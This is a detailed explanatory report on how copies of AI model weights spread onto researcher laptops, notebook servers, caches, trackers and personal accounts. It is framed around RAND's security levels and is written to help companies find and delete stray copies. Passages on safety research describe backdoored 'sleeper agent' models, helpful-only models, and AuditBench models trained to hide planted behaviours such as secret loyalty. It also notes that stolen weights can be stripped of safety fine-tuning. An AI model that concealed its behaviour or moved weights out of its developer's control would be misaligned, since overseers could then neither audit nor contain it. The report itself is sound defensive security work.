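# Model Weights on Researcher Laptops, Notebooks and Development Machines

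## Model weights and how researchers use them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers set during training. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a long calculation that converts text to numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights are the multipliers and offsets in that calculation. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them a little at a time until the predictions are good. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, does not change them.

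Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access to the models over the internet. Their researchers work with weights every day and tend to make copies as they do. Many of those copies are stored on guarded servers, but others can end up on a laptop, in a folder on a notebook server or in a researcher's personal cloud account, where the security team may not know they exist.

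### What a holder of the weights can do

RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, studied how AI companies could prevent the theft of their models. It focused on the weights because they are the product of everything expensive about building a model. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Rebuilding such a model would mean assembling the chips, data and know-how again, but someone who already has the weights needs only the architecture and computing power for inference. RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The architecture is the plan of layers that the weights fit into, and a thief may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

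*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares a stolen weight file with a stolen training recipe. The file gives a thief "immediate, deployable capability", whereas the recipe is valuable only to a thief with the chips and engineers to use it.

A thief can run stolen weights without the developer's safeguards. Some of these safeguards depend on the company's servers: filters that check requests and answers, logs, usage limits and the option of closing an account. They don't apply when someone runs the weights on their own hardware, and the company can't see how the model is being used. The other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests. They are copied with the file, but Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights,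 pointed out that whoever steals the weights can remove the safety fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and it can remove a behaviour as well as add one. The company also can't recall the file once it is on someone else's disk.

Weights are stored on disk as checkpoints, each a file or set of files that holds a model's weights at one point in training. Long training runs crash, so the software saves checkpoints at intervals and engineers restart from the last good one. Checkpoints made for this purpose also hold the optimiser state, the values that the training algorithm tracks for each weight, which checkpoints meant only for running the model leave out. Researchers also keep intermediate checkpoints for other reasons, for example to see when an ability appeared or to go back to a version from before something went wrong. What people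 call "the model" is therefore usually a collection of checkpoints (terabytes each for the largest models), most of which can be run.

### The machines in a research project

A typical project passes through five kinds of machine. The arrangement differs between companies, and one computer sometimes does two of the jobs.

Researchers use laptops to read papers, write code, draw graphs and connect to other systems. A laptop cannot run a frontier model (one at or beyond the current state of the art) at a useful speed, but it runs small models well enough, and plenty of research starts on those.

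Researchers first run new code on a development machine, often a remote computer with one or a few graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation). They check that the code works on a handful of examples before paying for a full run. If the code loads a model, the test needs a checkpoint.

Researchers do exploratory work in notebooks, which are interactive documents whose code runs piece by piece in a live process. A notebook server hosts them. The researcher loads a checkpoint once and keeps it in memory for hours while trying prompts, taking measurements, plotting graphs, and changing a line of code and measuring again.

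Researchers do full-scale runs on the computing cluster, which has hundreds or thousands of GPUs that many teams share through a queue. Each training job reads a starting checkpoint from central storage and writes new ones back to it. Central storage also holds the datasets, the logs and the official copies of the weights.

Researchers move back and forth between these machines. After a strange result on the cluster, a researcher goes back to a notebook with the checkpoint that produced it, and after finding a bug there, goes back to the development machine. According to Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, weights are mostly kept in data centres but in 2025 were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Her remark is informed but not based on a count. She expected companies to scale the practice back.

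### Outputs and internals

Much research can be done without access to the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses the standard terms for two levels of access. Black-box access lets a person only send queries and observe the outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it processes a text) and the gradients (how a small change in each weight would alter the result). Benchmark scores, user studies and most attempts to talk a model into misbehaving need only black-box access, so the model stays on a server and the researcher's laptop holds only transcripts.

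Fine-tuning is different because it uses gradients and changes the weights. Much debugging is different too. When a model produces garbage after an engineer converts it to a new format, the quickest way to find the fault is often to compare its activations, layer by layer, with those of a working version.

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, depends almost by definition on access to the model's internals. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) checked whether fine-tuning had left an obvious trace in a model. They ran the fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 passages of web text, recorded the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of each passage, and took the average difference between the two models. They then decoded that difference into words and counted how many related to the training objective. A chat interface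 does not provide these activations. They also blended the two models, computing each new weight as (1 − *q*) times the original value plus *q* times the fine-tuned one, with *q* between 0 and 1. Blending requires software that can work on the weights themselves, so access to activations is not enough.

The SL5 Task Force makes a similar division. Its March 2026 draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), lists training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out a model's internal computations) as work for systems with direct access to weights, which would sit in isolated enclaves. Experiments that AI models carry out would run elsewhere on the network. Inference is on the list because the server that answers a query holds the weights, even though the person who asked does not.

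How much safety research needs access to model internals is less settled than the definitions suggest. Bucknall and Chan argue that white-box access permits stronger attacks and far more scrutiny. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got mixed results when they had an AI agent look for behaviours they had planted in test models. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best black-box tool, in which a second model writes many text openings for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. Success stayed about the same on a second group, and on models trained more thoroughly to hide their behaviour, tools that had helped on the easy targets often made the agent do worse. One tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, cut overall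 success to 22.3%. These results probably partly reflect the limits of the agent, a small model that often failed to turn good evidence into a hypothesis. The best black-box tool also bypassed the chat format, which a public chat product does not allow. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that an auditor with the weights always does better than one without them.

Researchers who need a model's internals may not need their own copy of the weights. RAND holds that most uses of weights do not require free read access to the whole set, so companies can offer copy-resistant interfaces instead. The measurement by Wang and colleagues would work through such an interface, because a server could run both models and send back only the averages. Debugging is less suited to one, because the person doing it does not yet know which numbers to ask for.

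### Hazardous checkpoints

Most research checkpoints interest only the people who made them. A few would be harmful in themselves if they leaked, and safety researchers make some of these on purpose.

A "helpful-only" model follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse. Developers use such models to find out what a system could do if misused, since refusals hide its abilities. They also use them to produce examples of bad behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues used a helpful-only version of Claude to write conversations in which an AI system misbehaves.

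Another is a model with a backdoor, which acts normally until a particular trigger appears in the input. Hubinger and colleagues published the best-known examples, called "sleeper agents", in 2024.

AuditBench supplies a third kind, models with hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues started from Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released openly, and chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained each behaviour into the model in two ways, using either 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, or 40,000 invented documents describing it. The resulting models often admitted the behaviour when asked, which made them too easy a test, so the researchers used a second round of training, also in two versions, to stop them admitting it. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, training method and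 version of the second round.

A researcher who claims to be able to detect hidden aims in a model has to show it on a model whose hidden aims are already known, and the obvious way to get one is to build it. Wang and colleagues call these "model organisms", a term from biology, where fruit flies and mice play the same role. They also show why the number of these models keeps growing. Crude fine-tuning often damages a model's general abilities, and a damaged model may give misleading results about detection methods. The remedy is to train the same behaviour in several ways and compare the results, so careful work leaves more checkpoints than careless work does. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 models for one published set.

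The danger of such a file depends heavily on the underlying model. A flattering version of a public model adds little to what anyone could already make. Sheshadri and colleagues released all 56 of their models with the training data, but did not release the helpful-only Claude. Applying the same recipes to an unreleased frontier model would produce a file with that model's full abilities and either a backdoor or no refusals.

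RAND notes that once a developer has published a model's weights, there is no value in securing particular copies, so an ordinary download of Llama on a laptop is not a weight-security problem. A researcher's private fine-tune of that model may be one, because it is a new set of weights that the public does not have.

### RAND's five security levels

For weights that do need protection, RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the strongest attacker it should stop. The attacker descriptions below are from the 2024 study, as reproduced by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

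| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee who already has access |
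| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades |

RAND first asks companies to keep weights off local devices at SL2. It counts insiders among the biggest risks to a system at that level, but its benchmarks don't cover them until SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some well behind. SL5 was not achievable when RAND wrote, and the SL5 Task Force hopes to make it so by 2028 or 2029.

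The levels rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people (its conclusion says 31), including government security specialists, security staff at frontier AI companies and two experts on insider threats, and searched the literature for real cases. It used these sources to compile a list of 38 ways to steal weights. The experts rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, and RAND settled on scores that it describes as a centre of mass of opinion, not a calculated average. RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it was meant to stop. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would stop a determined major power.

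One of the 38 routes RAND lists is through additional, less secure copies. These include backups, research teams' local copies, checkpoints left over from training, and copies that a researcher meant to delete. RAND's real-world examples all involve other kinds of data, such as veterans' records on a stolen laptop, so they show that the route exists but not how often anyone has used it against weights. The same reasoning still applies to weights, because anyone who steals a copy has the model, even if the company's security is otherwise comprehensive and it has forgotten that the copy exists.

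Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing the main copy and, independently, a 20% chance of stealing a stray one. The chance of losing the weights is then 1 − (0.99 × 0.80), or 20.8%. Reducing the chance of stealing the main copy to 0.1% lowers the total only to 20.1%, while deleting the stray copy lowers it to 1%.

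## What counts as a copy of a model

A copy of a model's weights is any stored data that someone could use, with whatever else is available to them, to run the model or a close equivalent. A company can delete stray copies only if its staff recognise them, and many look nothing like the original checkpoint. A copy may be a quarter of the original's size, be split into thirty pieces, or sit inside a crash report.

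Whether something is a copy therefore depends on who holds it. An encrypted checkpoint is a copy for a thief only if the thief also has the key. A checkpoint on a machine far too small to run it is still a copy, because anyone with money can rent GPUs. "Close equivalent" is a matter of degree, best judged by performance on whatever made the original worth protecting.

A complete training recipe is not a copy, since a thief would still have to train the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that it is generally impossible to isolate such know-how as a single digital artefact, because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. Weights are always stored on a disk or in memory, so a company can, at least in principle, list every copy.

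### File sizes and transfer times

The size of a weight file follows from the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) and the number of bits that store each one:

bytes = parameters × bits ÷ 8

A model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 8 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 16 billion bytes, or 16 GB. Sending each gigabyte over a 1 Gbit/s network connection takes eight seconds, ignoring overheads.

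| Parameters | Size at 16 bits | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Size at 4 bits | Time at 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 2 min 8 s | 4 GB | 32 s |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 18 min 40 s | 35 GB | 4 min 40 s |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 4 h 27 min | 500 GB | 1 h 7 min |
| 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 12 h 27 min | 1.4 TB | 3 h 7 min |

The last row is the size of *Kimi K3*, which its developer describes as the first open model in the three-trillion class. A home connection that uploads at 100 Mbit/s would take ten times as long in every row.

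An ordinary work laptop has roughly 16 to 32 GB of memory and 512 GB to 1 TB of storage. The most expensive ones have about 128 GB of memory and up to 8 TB of storage. Any of them can store a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, and a 1 TB drive with enough free space can store a trillion-parameter one. Memory is the tighter limit because a model runs at a useful speed only if most of it fits in memory along with its working data. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) measured peak memory use of 53.6 GB for Llama 3.1 70B at 4 bits, compared with the 35 GB that the weights alone would need.

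A laptop can therefore store models that it can't run. The storage figure is the important one for security, because whoever takes the file can run it elsewhere. Running it need not be expensive at 4 bits. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) notes that the 70-billion-parameter Llama needs at least two 80 GB GPUs at 16 bits but fits on one at 4 bits.

### Versions at lower precision

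Converting weights to fewer bits is called quantisation. The simplest method takes a small group of weights, finds the lowest and highest, and rounds every weight in the group to the nearest of a few evenly spaced levels between them. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, give the formula for a weight *x* and *b* bits:

stored value = round((*x* − min) ÷ (max − min) × (2^*b* − 1))

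Four bits can represent 16 levels. If the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45, the levels are 0.05 apart. A weight of 0.12 is 8.4 steps above the lowest level, so it is stored as 8, which the software later reads as 0.10. The original 0.12 can't be recovered. Plain rounding works poorly at 4 bits, so the popular tools use sample text to choose the roundings that change the model's behavior least.

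Real 4-bit files are a little larger than the table suggests. Each group of weights needs its own scale and starting point, and storing these as two 16-bit numbers for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight. Developers also leave some sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026), files shrank by a factor of about 3.4. At that ratio, a 140 GB model would be about 41 GB.

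How closely the smaller file matches the original depends on how much ability the model keeps after rounding. Kurtić and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations on the three sizes of Llama 3.1. The 4-bit versions kept about 99.4% of the original score on an older set of benchmarks. On a harder set, the 8-billion-parameter model kept 96.1%, the 70-billion one 97.4% and the 405-billion one 98.9%. Large models, which most need protection, seem to lose least. *K2-Horizon* (2026) fits this pattern: a model of 375 billion parameters lost 0.6 points and one of 32 billion lost 1.1.

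Results are less reassuring for agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites work by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit versions lost 1% to 3% on tool use but 10% to 15% on realistic application tasks. Mehboob and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of accuracy when they gave four coding models 115 competition problems, three times each, and let the models run and revise their programs. But the test was small, and the models solved few of the problems. The largest model's accuracy fell from 13.9% to about 11% under both conversion methods, which would be a serious loss if it were real.

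Their totals also hid a change in how the smallest model solved problems. At 16 bits it solved 17 without running its code and 10 after running it, while with one of the 4-bit methods it solved none without running its code and 25 after. A researcher studying how the model behaves should probably care about this difference, though someone who only wants the model's abilities might not.

The quality of the conversion also matters. In the Finnish test, Llama 3.1 70B scored 95.3% at 16 bits and 92.1% at 4 bits, but only 65.1% with an 8-bit method that should have lost less quality than the 4-bit one. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says the Laguna models got noticeably worse, mostly at agentic coding, when converted directly to one 4-bit format. The developers recovered nearly all of the lost quality by training the 4-bit version to match the higher-precision one. A thief who took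 only a badly converted file could not do this, because the training requires the higher-precision weights. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026), whose tests include a 7-billion-parameter model, calls 4-bit weights "a significant challenge" even with everything else at higher precision.

The losses grow quickly below 4 bits. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) gives average scores for Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, of 72.7 at 16 bits, 70.9 at 3 bits and 58.7 at 2 bits with uniform rounding. Choosing more carefully which parts to compress raised the 2-bit score to 62.6.

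On this evidence, a competent 4-bit version is a copy, though not a perfect one. RAND adopted the same working assumption in 2024, advising that estimates of how much data a thief would have to take should use 4 bits per weight, whatever precision the company itself uses. Researchers already treat 4-bit versions as good enough for serious work. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden computation in language models, ran DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (a trillion) from public 4-bit versions because the available GPUs could not hold larger ones.

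Some newer models are released with most of their weights already at 4 bits, so the 4-bit file is the released model itself and no one has to convert it to get the smaller size. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) lists gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2 Thinking and a DeepSeek release as examples. Their developers keep the more sensitive parts at higher precision, and at least Moonshot AI and DeepSeek also rounded the weights during training so that the model could adapt. Moonshot claims in *Kimi K2 Thinking* that its result is lossless.

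### Checkpoints for resuming training

The optimiser state can take up several times as much space as the weights. Adam, a common optimiser, stores two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the squared gradient. Training software often keeps the weights at 16 bits and the optimiser's numbers at 32, as in the set-up that *MobileMoE* (2026) describes. Each parameter then takes 10 bytes with Adam, 2 for the weight and 8 for the two averages.

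Some training systems also keep a 32-bit "master" version of every weight, because many updates are so small that rounding would erase them. This adds 4 bytes per weight, for a total of 14. A resumable checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model would take 700 GB without master weights and 980 GB with them, compared with 140 GB for the 16-bit weights alone.

A checkpoint that contains both the weights and the optimiser's numbers is plainly a copy. Its size gives little protection, since anyone who can open it can discard the optimiser's numbers and keep the rest. People can overlook the master weights, which are a higher-precision copy of the model's weights. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) the optimiser holds them, so a researcher who deleted the model files from a checkpoint of that kind but kept the optimiser files would still have the whole model. The gradient averages alone are not a copy, because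 they describe recent changes to the weights rather than the weights themselves.

### Shards and other fragments

Engineers usually split large checkpoints into numbered files called shards. Suppose a 140 GB checkpoint is split into 30 shards of just under 5 GB each. One shard might hold two or three complete layers of an 80-layer model, which isn't enough to run the model, so a security team that judged each file separately would find no copy. Together, the 30 shards are a copy if one person can access them all, even if they are on 30 different machines.

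The same applies to pieces much smaller than a shard, because what counts is the total a person can collect. RAND warns that a program that returns a single weight on request can return all of them if someone runs it often enough.

It is harder to say how much of a model someone must have for it to count as a copy. In a conventional model every token passes through every layer, so a model missing a block of layers works much worse. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many blocks ("experts") and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 125-billion-parameter model that *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) uses as a test case, has 512 experts in each layer and picks 10 for each token. Someone with a quarter of the experts from every layer, plus the routers and other shared parts, might be able to build a weaker but working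 model.

RAND says that stealing part of a mixture-of-experts model, such as 25%, might provide dangerous capabilities, but that it is "not clear" that 1% of the weights is useful to anyone or needs protecting. Both are expert judgements in a young field, and RAND expects that people may find further ways to get by with less. For a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, 25% is 125 GB and 1% is 5 GB. Five gigabytes would hold an entire 8-billion-parameter model, but 1% of a large model is only a few disconnected matrices. A quarter of the experts from every layer would also be worth much more to a thief than the first quarter of the layers with all their experts.

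### Adapters and difference files

Fine-tuning need not produce a new full-sized file. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, introduced a method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small addition to them. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, the fine-tuned model uses

*W*′ = *W* + *AB*

where *A* is a tall, narrow matrix and *B* a short, wide one. The shared inner dimension, called the rank, determines how many numbers the addition needs. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix at rank 16, *A* is 4096 × 16 and *B* is 16 × 4096. Together they have 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 numbers, while *W* has 16,777,216, which is 128 times as many.

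The saving over a whole model can be far greater, because researchers may use a lower rank and adapt only some of the matrices. *LoRA* reports a 10,000-fold reduction in trainable parameters for GPT-3, which has 175 billion. That leaves about 17.5 million numbers, stored in a file called an adapter. At 16 bits per number, the adapter takes up 35 MB, compared with 350 GB for the full model, and would transfer over a 1 Gbit/s connection in under a third of a second. It is also about as large as a slide presentation, so software that recognises weight files by their size would be unlikely to detect it.

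If the base model is public, the adapter counts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, because anyone who has the adapter can download the base, combine the two and run the result. A 35 MB adapter that gives an open model a backdoor deserves the same care as the full checkpoint.

If the base model is secret, the adapter alone is not a copy, because it can't be used without the base. Someone who has the adapter and then obtains the base has a copy of the full model. A researcher who merges the two to simplify testing also creates a copy, by adding the adapter's update *AB* to the base weights *W* once and saving the result. *S-LoRA* (2023) notes that the original LoRA work suggested merging before running the model. The merged file is an ordinary full-sized checkpoint and contains nearly everything in the secret base.

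A difference file is made by subtracting the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. It has one number for every parameter, so it can be as large as the model itself, and it looks like a checkpoint. It counts as a copy in the same cases as an adapter does. If the original model is public, anyone with the difference file can download the original and add the two together to recover the fine-tuned model exactly, apart from rounding. The difference file can't be run on its own if the original is secret. If both models are secret, a thief who already has either one can use the difference file to work out the other.

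The blended models that Wang and colleagues made belong here too. Anyone who has the original and knows *q*, the fine-tuned model's share of the blend, can recover the fine-tuned model:

fine-tuned = original + (blend − original) ÷ *q*

Dividing by a small *q* also magnifies rounding error, so the reconstruction is good when *q* is one half but rough when the blend contains only a trace of the fine-tuned model.

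### Models trained on another model's outputs

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is often smaller and may have a different architecture, and none of its weights need to match the teacher's. RAND still includes "mimicry" in the scope of its study alongside theft and copying, and treats distillation as a way a company can lose a model even if the rest of its security is sound.

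A student model counts as a copy only if it closely matches the original, and someone has to test this for each ability that matters. A small model trained on a frontier model's replies to customers is unlikely to have picked up that model's skill at finding software flaws. A student trained on many thousands of worked examples of finding flaws might come close at that task, but not at others. It is usually better to treat the student as a new model and protect it according to what it can do. A dangerous student is harder to secure if it is small, because 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each fit on an ordinary memory stick.

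The teacher's saved outputs are not a copy, because whoever holds them still has to train a model. But some processes called "distillation" start from a copy. The Laguna developers used the term for repairing a 4-bit model, where the student began as a rounded version of the teacher's weights and so was a copy before training started.

### Weights left in memory

A computer has to load a model's weights into memory before it can run the model. The weights often pass through main memory on the way to the GPU, and on a laptop they may stay there. The contents of memory are normally lost when the power goes off, but the operating system can write them to disk without the user asking.

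The operating system can write model weights to swap space, an area of the disk that takes the overflow when main memory is full. Loading a 16 GB model on a laptop with 16 GB of memory will probably push part of the model there. A laptop also saves its memory to disk when it hibernates. A crash dump is a file with the contents of a program's memory at the moment the program failed, which engineers use to find the fault.

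A few hundred megabytes of weights in swap space usually don't count as a copy, because they are only a fragment of the model. A crash dump can be a copy if the program had the whole model in main memory and the dump is complete. The weights would be mixed with other data, but someone who knows the architecture knows the size of each matrix to look for. An ordinary dump may leave out the GPU's memory, along with any weights stored only there. A security team can't tell from the file's name or size whether a dump contains the whole model, so someone has to check how the program loaded the model and what the dump includes.

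Weights in live memory are a copy available to anyone who can read that memory. Disk encryption does not protect this copy, because the processor needs the weights decrypted to use them. From SL4 upwards, RAND requires confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data from the rest of the machine while a program is using it. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step for protecting weights, but RAND did not consider it ready for production in mid-2024.

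## How copies reach laptops, notebooks, caches and personal accounts

Researchers make some copies of model weights deliberately, by saving or uploading a file, and software makes others as a side effect of loading, training or backing up a model. When a security team looks for stray copies, researchers can report the ones they made deliberately but may not know that the others exist.

The manuals of common research tools explain how both happen. The tools below are mostly public, since large AI companies write much of their own software and rarely publish the manuals. In-house tools may have different defaults, but slow downloads and crashed runs affect them too, so they probably keep extra copies for much the same reasons.

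### Caches

The first time a program loads a model by name, the loading library downloads the files to a cache on disk, and later loads read them from there. The best-known such library comes from Hugging Face, a company whose website, the Hub, hosts public models and private ones that only their owners and invited colleagues can open.

Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* gives the default location for downloaded models as a hidden folder in the user's home directory, separate from any project's folder. Many other programs use the same folder, including vLLM, which runs models on servers, and llama.cpp, which people often use to run models on laptops. Sharing the folder avoids downloading a model twice. A researcher who deletes a finished project's folder leaves the downloaded model in the shared one.

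Each model has its own folder in the cache, with a name that includes the model's owner and name. The library stores each file under a name computed from its contents (a string of 64 letters and digits for a large file). For each version of the model, it creates shortcuts with ordinary file names that lead to the stored files. If two versions share a file, the library stores it once. On Windows machines that don't allow these shortcuts, the library stores a full set of files for every version.

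Old versions of a model stay on the disk when the user downloads a new one, in case the user needs them again. According to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*, "cached files are never deleted from your local directory". A sample listing in that guide has two versions of BERT, an older language model, one last modified two years before. They are 1.5 GB and 1.4 GB but take up 1.9 GB together because they share files. Versions of a model that someone is still fine-tuning would share much less, because ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly every weight. Ten versions of a 16 GB model could take up close to 160 GB.

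Someone has to clean the cache by hand on each machine. The user runs a command that lists the models and versions, then selects the ones to remove and confirms. The command deletes a stored file only if no remaining version uses it. Newer releases of the tool can also remove all outdated versions at once, according to a list of its functions from Nous Research, an AI company, but this still leaves the current version of every model.

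Users can move the cache to another disk by changing a setting. A research group might point everyone's cache at one shared folder to store one copy of a model instead of twenty. But anyone with access to the folder can then read every private model that any member has loaded.

### Notebooks

Where a notebook's code runs determines where its saved files end up, although the notebook looks much the same in a browser wherever that is. If the code runs on the researcher's laptop, the file goes onto the laptop's disk. If it runs on a company server, the file stays there unless the researcher downloads it. If it runs on a hosted service, the file goes onto the service's machine, and what happens to it then depends on the service's rules.

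Google Colab is a popular hosted notebook service with a free version. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, the code runs on a virtual machine (a simulated computer on shared hardware) private to the user's account. Google deletes the machine after it has been idle for a while, and generally within 12 hours even if it is in use, or 24 on the top subscription. The notebook is stored separately in Google Drive. Sharing it shares its text, code and output but not the files on the virtual machine, so a colleague who opens it does not get the model.

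Files on a Colab virtual machine are lost when the machine is deleted. This is good for security, but it gives researchers a reason to save their checkpoints somewhere permanent. UW-Madison Data Science's *Google Colab* gives the standard advice, which is to connect ("mount") Google Drive to the notebook. Drive then appears as an ordinary folder, and files saved there remain after the session ends. If the researcher signed in with a personal Google account, the employer can't see or delete a checkpoint saved there.

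Mounting Google Drive gives any code in the notebook access to every file in the account. Google usually makes users approve this for each new virtual machine, although some notebooks reconnect automatically. While Drive is mounted, any code the user runs can read a checkpoint saved months earlier, including code in a package they installed without reading it.

Companies can close this route by paying for Colab Enterprise, where Drive mounting does not work. Mounting also doesn't work when Colab's interface runs code on the user's own computer. Neither restriction affects a researcher who opens ordinary Colab with a private account.

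It is also getting harder to tell where a notebook is running. Real Python's *Google Colab* notes that people can now use Colab's machines from their own editor and terminal. A researcher may have two windows open in the same editor, one connected to the laptop and the other to Google, and the same save command will put the weights in a different place in each.

### Checkpoints and uploads during training

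Training software makes many more copies than loading software does. Hugging Face's *Trainer* describes a widely used program that saves a checkpoint every 500 steps and never deletes any unless the user sets a limit. A run of 10,000 steps therefore leaves 20 checkpoints. For a model with 8 billion parameters, at 10 bytes each including the optimiser state, they take up 1.6 TB (20 × 80 GB). By default, the checkpoints go into a folder called "tmp_trainer", a name that suggests they are temporary.

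Trainer can also upload the model to the Hub, though this feature is off by default. When a researcher turns it on, Trainer uploads the model in the background at each save, using the login stored on the machine. The model goes into the researcher's own account unless they put the employer's organisation name before the model's name. The new repository (the model's folder on the Hub) is public unless the researcher asks for a private one or the organisation has made private the default. The privacy setting has no effect on a repository that already exists, so it can't correct a mistake made on an earlier run.

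Code that uploads a model to the Hugging Face Hub without specifying an owner or visibility can publish an unreleased model under a researcher's own name. In a forum thread, *Save model to private by default via push_to_hub()*, a user reports noticing that a model they had uploaded from a notebook was public, and asks how to change the default. This mistake is harder to make with the Hub's web form, which has the user choose the owner and decide whether the model is public, as Hugging Face explains in its guide to sharing models.

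Anyone who copies the stored login from a laptop may be able to download any private model the researcher can, even if the laptop holds no weights.

Another route is through experiment trackers, services that record the settings and results of training runs so that a team can compare them. Many can also store the models. Weights & Biases, which makes one of the most popular trackers, says that Trainer sends it nothing until the user turns reporting on. Reporting sends measurements but not the model. A separate setting uploads either every checkpoint or the final model, and it applies to every later run until it is removed. A researcher who turns it on for an experiment with a public model and forgets about it will also upload the next model, even if that one is confidential.

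By default, these uploads go to storage that the tracker company rents from Google in the United States. For sensitive files, Weights & Biases' *Manage artifact storage and memory allocation* recommends that customers either host the tracker privately or have it record a file's location without uploading the file.

The tracker also leaves files on the training machine, in separate folders for pending uploads, its cache and downloads. Clearing the cache requires a command, which may not clear everything. One user reported on GitHub that they had run it and still found 70 GB of data in the folder for pending uploads. In another complaint, *Changing path or removing cache of artifacts*, the same kind of files kept filling a 25 GB allowance on a shared computer, and the user was deleting them by hand. The current manual gives a different location for pending uploads than the GitHub report does,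 so the company may have since fixed the problem. Both users found the files only because they had run out of space, so they might not have noticed them on a machine with a bigger disk.

Software sometimes uploads a model because of a bug. In 2024 the programmer mgerstgrasser submitted *Bugfix*, a correction to the code that connects Trainer to Weights & Biases. The code had been uploading the initial checkpoint, which is the model before training. That would be harmless for a public model, but a researcher fine-tuning a secret one would have sent it to an outside company. A Trainer maintainer replied that the team does not actively maintain such connections and leaves them to their contributors.

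Trackers can also help a security team, because their registers record which checkpoints exist and who made them, though only for checkpoints that someone has uploaded. An evaluation tool from the German company Aleph Alpha loads checkpoints from such a register, and Aleph Alpha's *Weights and Biases Integration with Eval-Framework* lists central storage of checkpoints as one of the benefits. A company that runs its own tracker and has researchers register everything there probably knows more about its copies than one that bans trackers and leaves researchers to keep files wherever they can.

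AI agents make it harder to distinguish copies that a person chose to make from copies that software made. Hugging Face now offers storage "buckets", which it suggests for training checkpoints, among other things. The instructions that Nous Research supplies with its Hermes agent cover copying files to these buckets and keeping folders in sync with them. A researcher who asks an agent to save the results somewhere safe has asked for a copy, but may not have had a bucket in mind and may not find out that the agent used one unless they read its log.

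### Shared disks, images and workspaces

Computing clusters usually have a scratch disk, a large, fast disk that many people share for temporary files. Home directories tend to have small storage limits, such as the 25 GB in the complaint above, so researchers move their caches and checkpoints to scratch. Administrators often delete old scratch files automatically, but until then other people on the cluster may be able to read a checkpoint if its owner left the permissions loose.

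Some training software deletes its temporary copies of checkpoints. Ray is a framework for spreading a training run over many machines. An example in Ray's *Configuring Persistent Storage* writes each checkpoint to a temporary folder, copies it to cloud storage and then lets Python delete the folder. This leaves one copy in a known place, unless something kills the program after it starts writing the checkpoint and before Python deletes the folder.

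A container image packages a program with all the files it needs, so that the program runs the same way on any machine. If a checkpoint is in the project folder when an engineer builds the image, the engineer can include it by accident, and then everyone who downloads the image also downloads the weights. Deleting the checkpoint in a later build step may not remove it, because an image consists of layers that each record changes to the one before. The later layer hides the file, but the earlier one still contains it.

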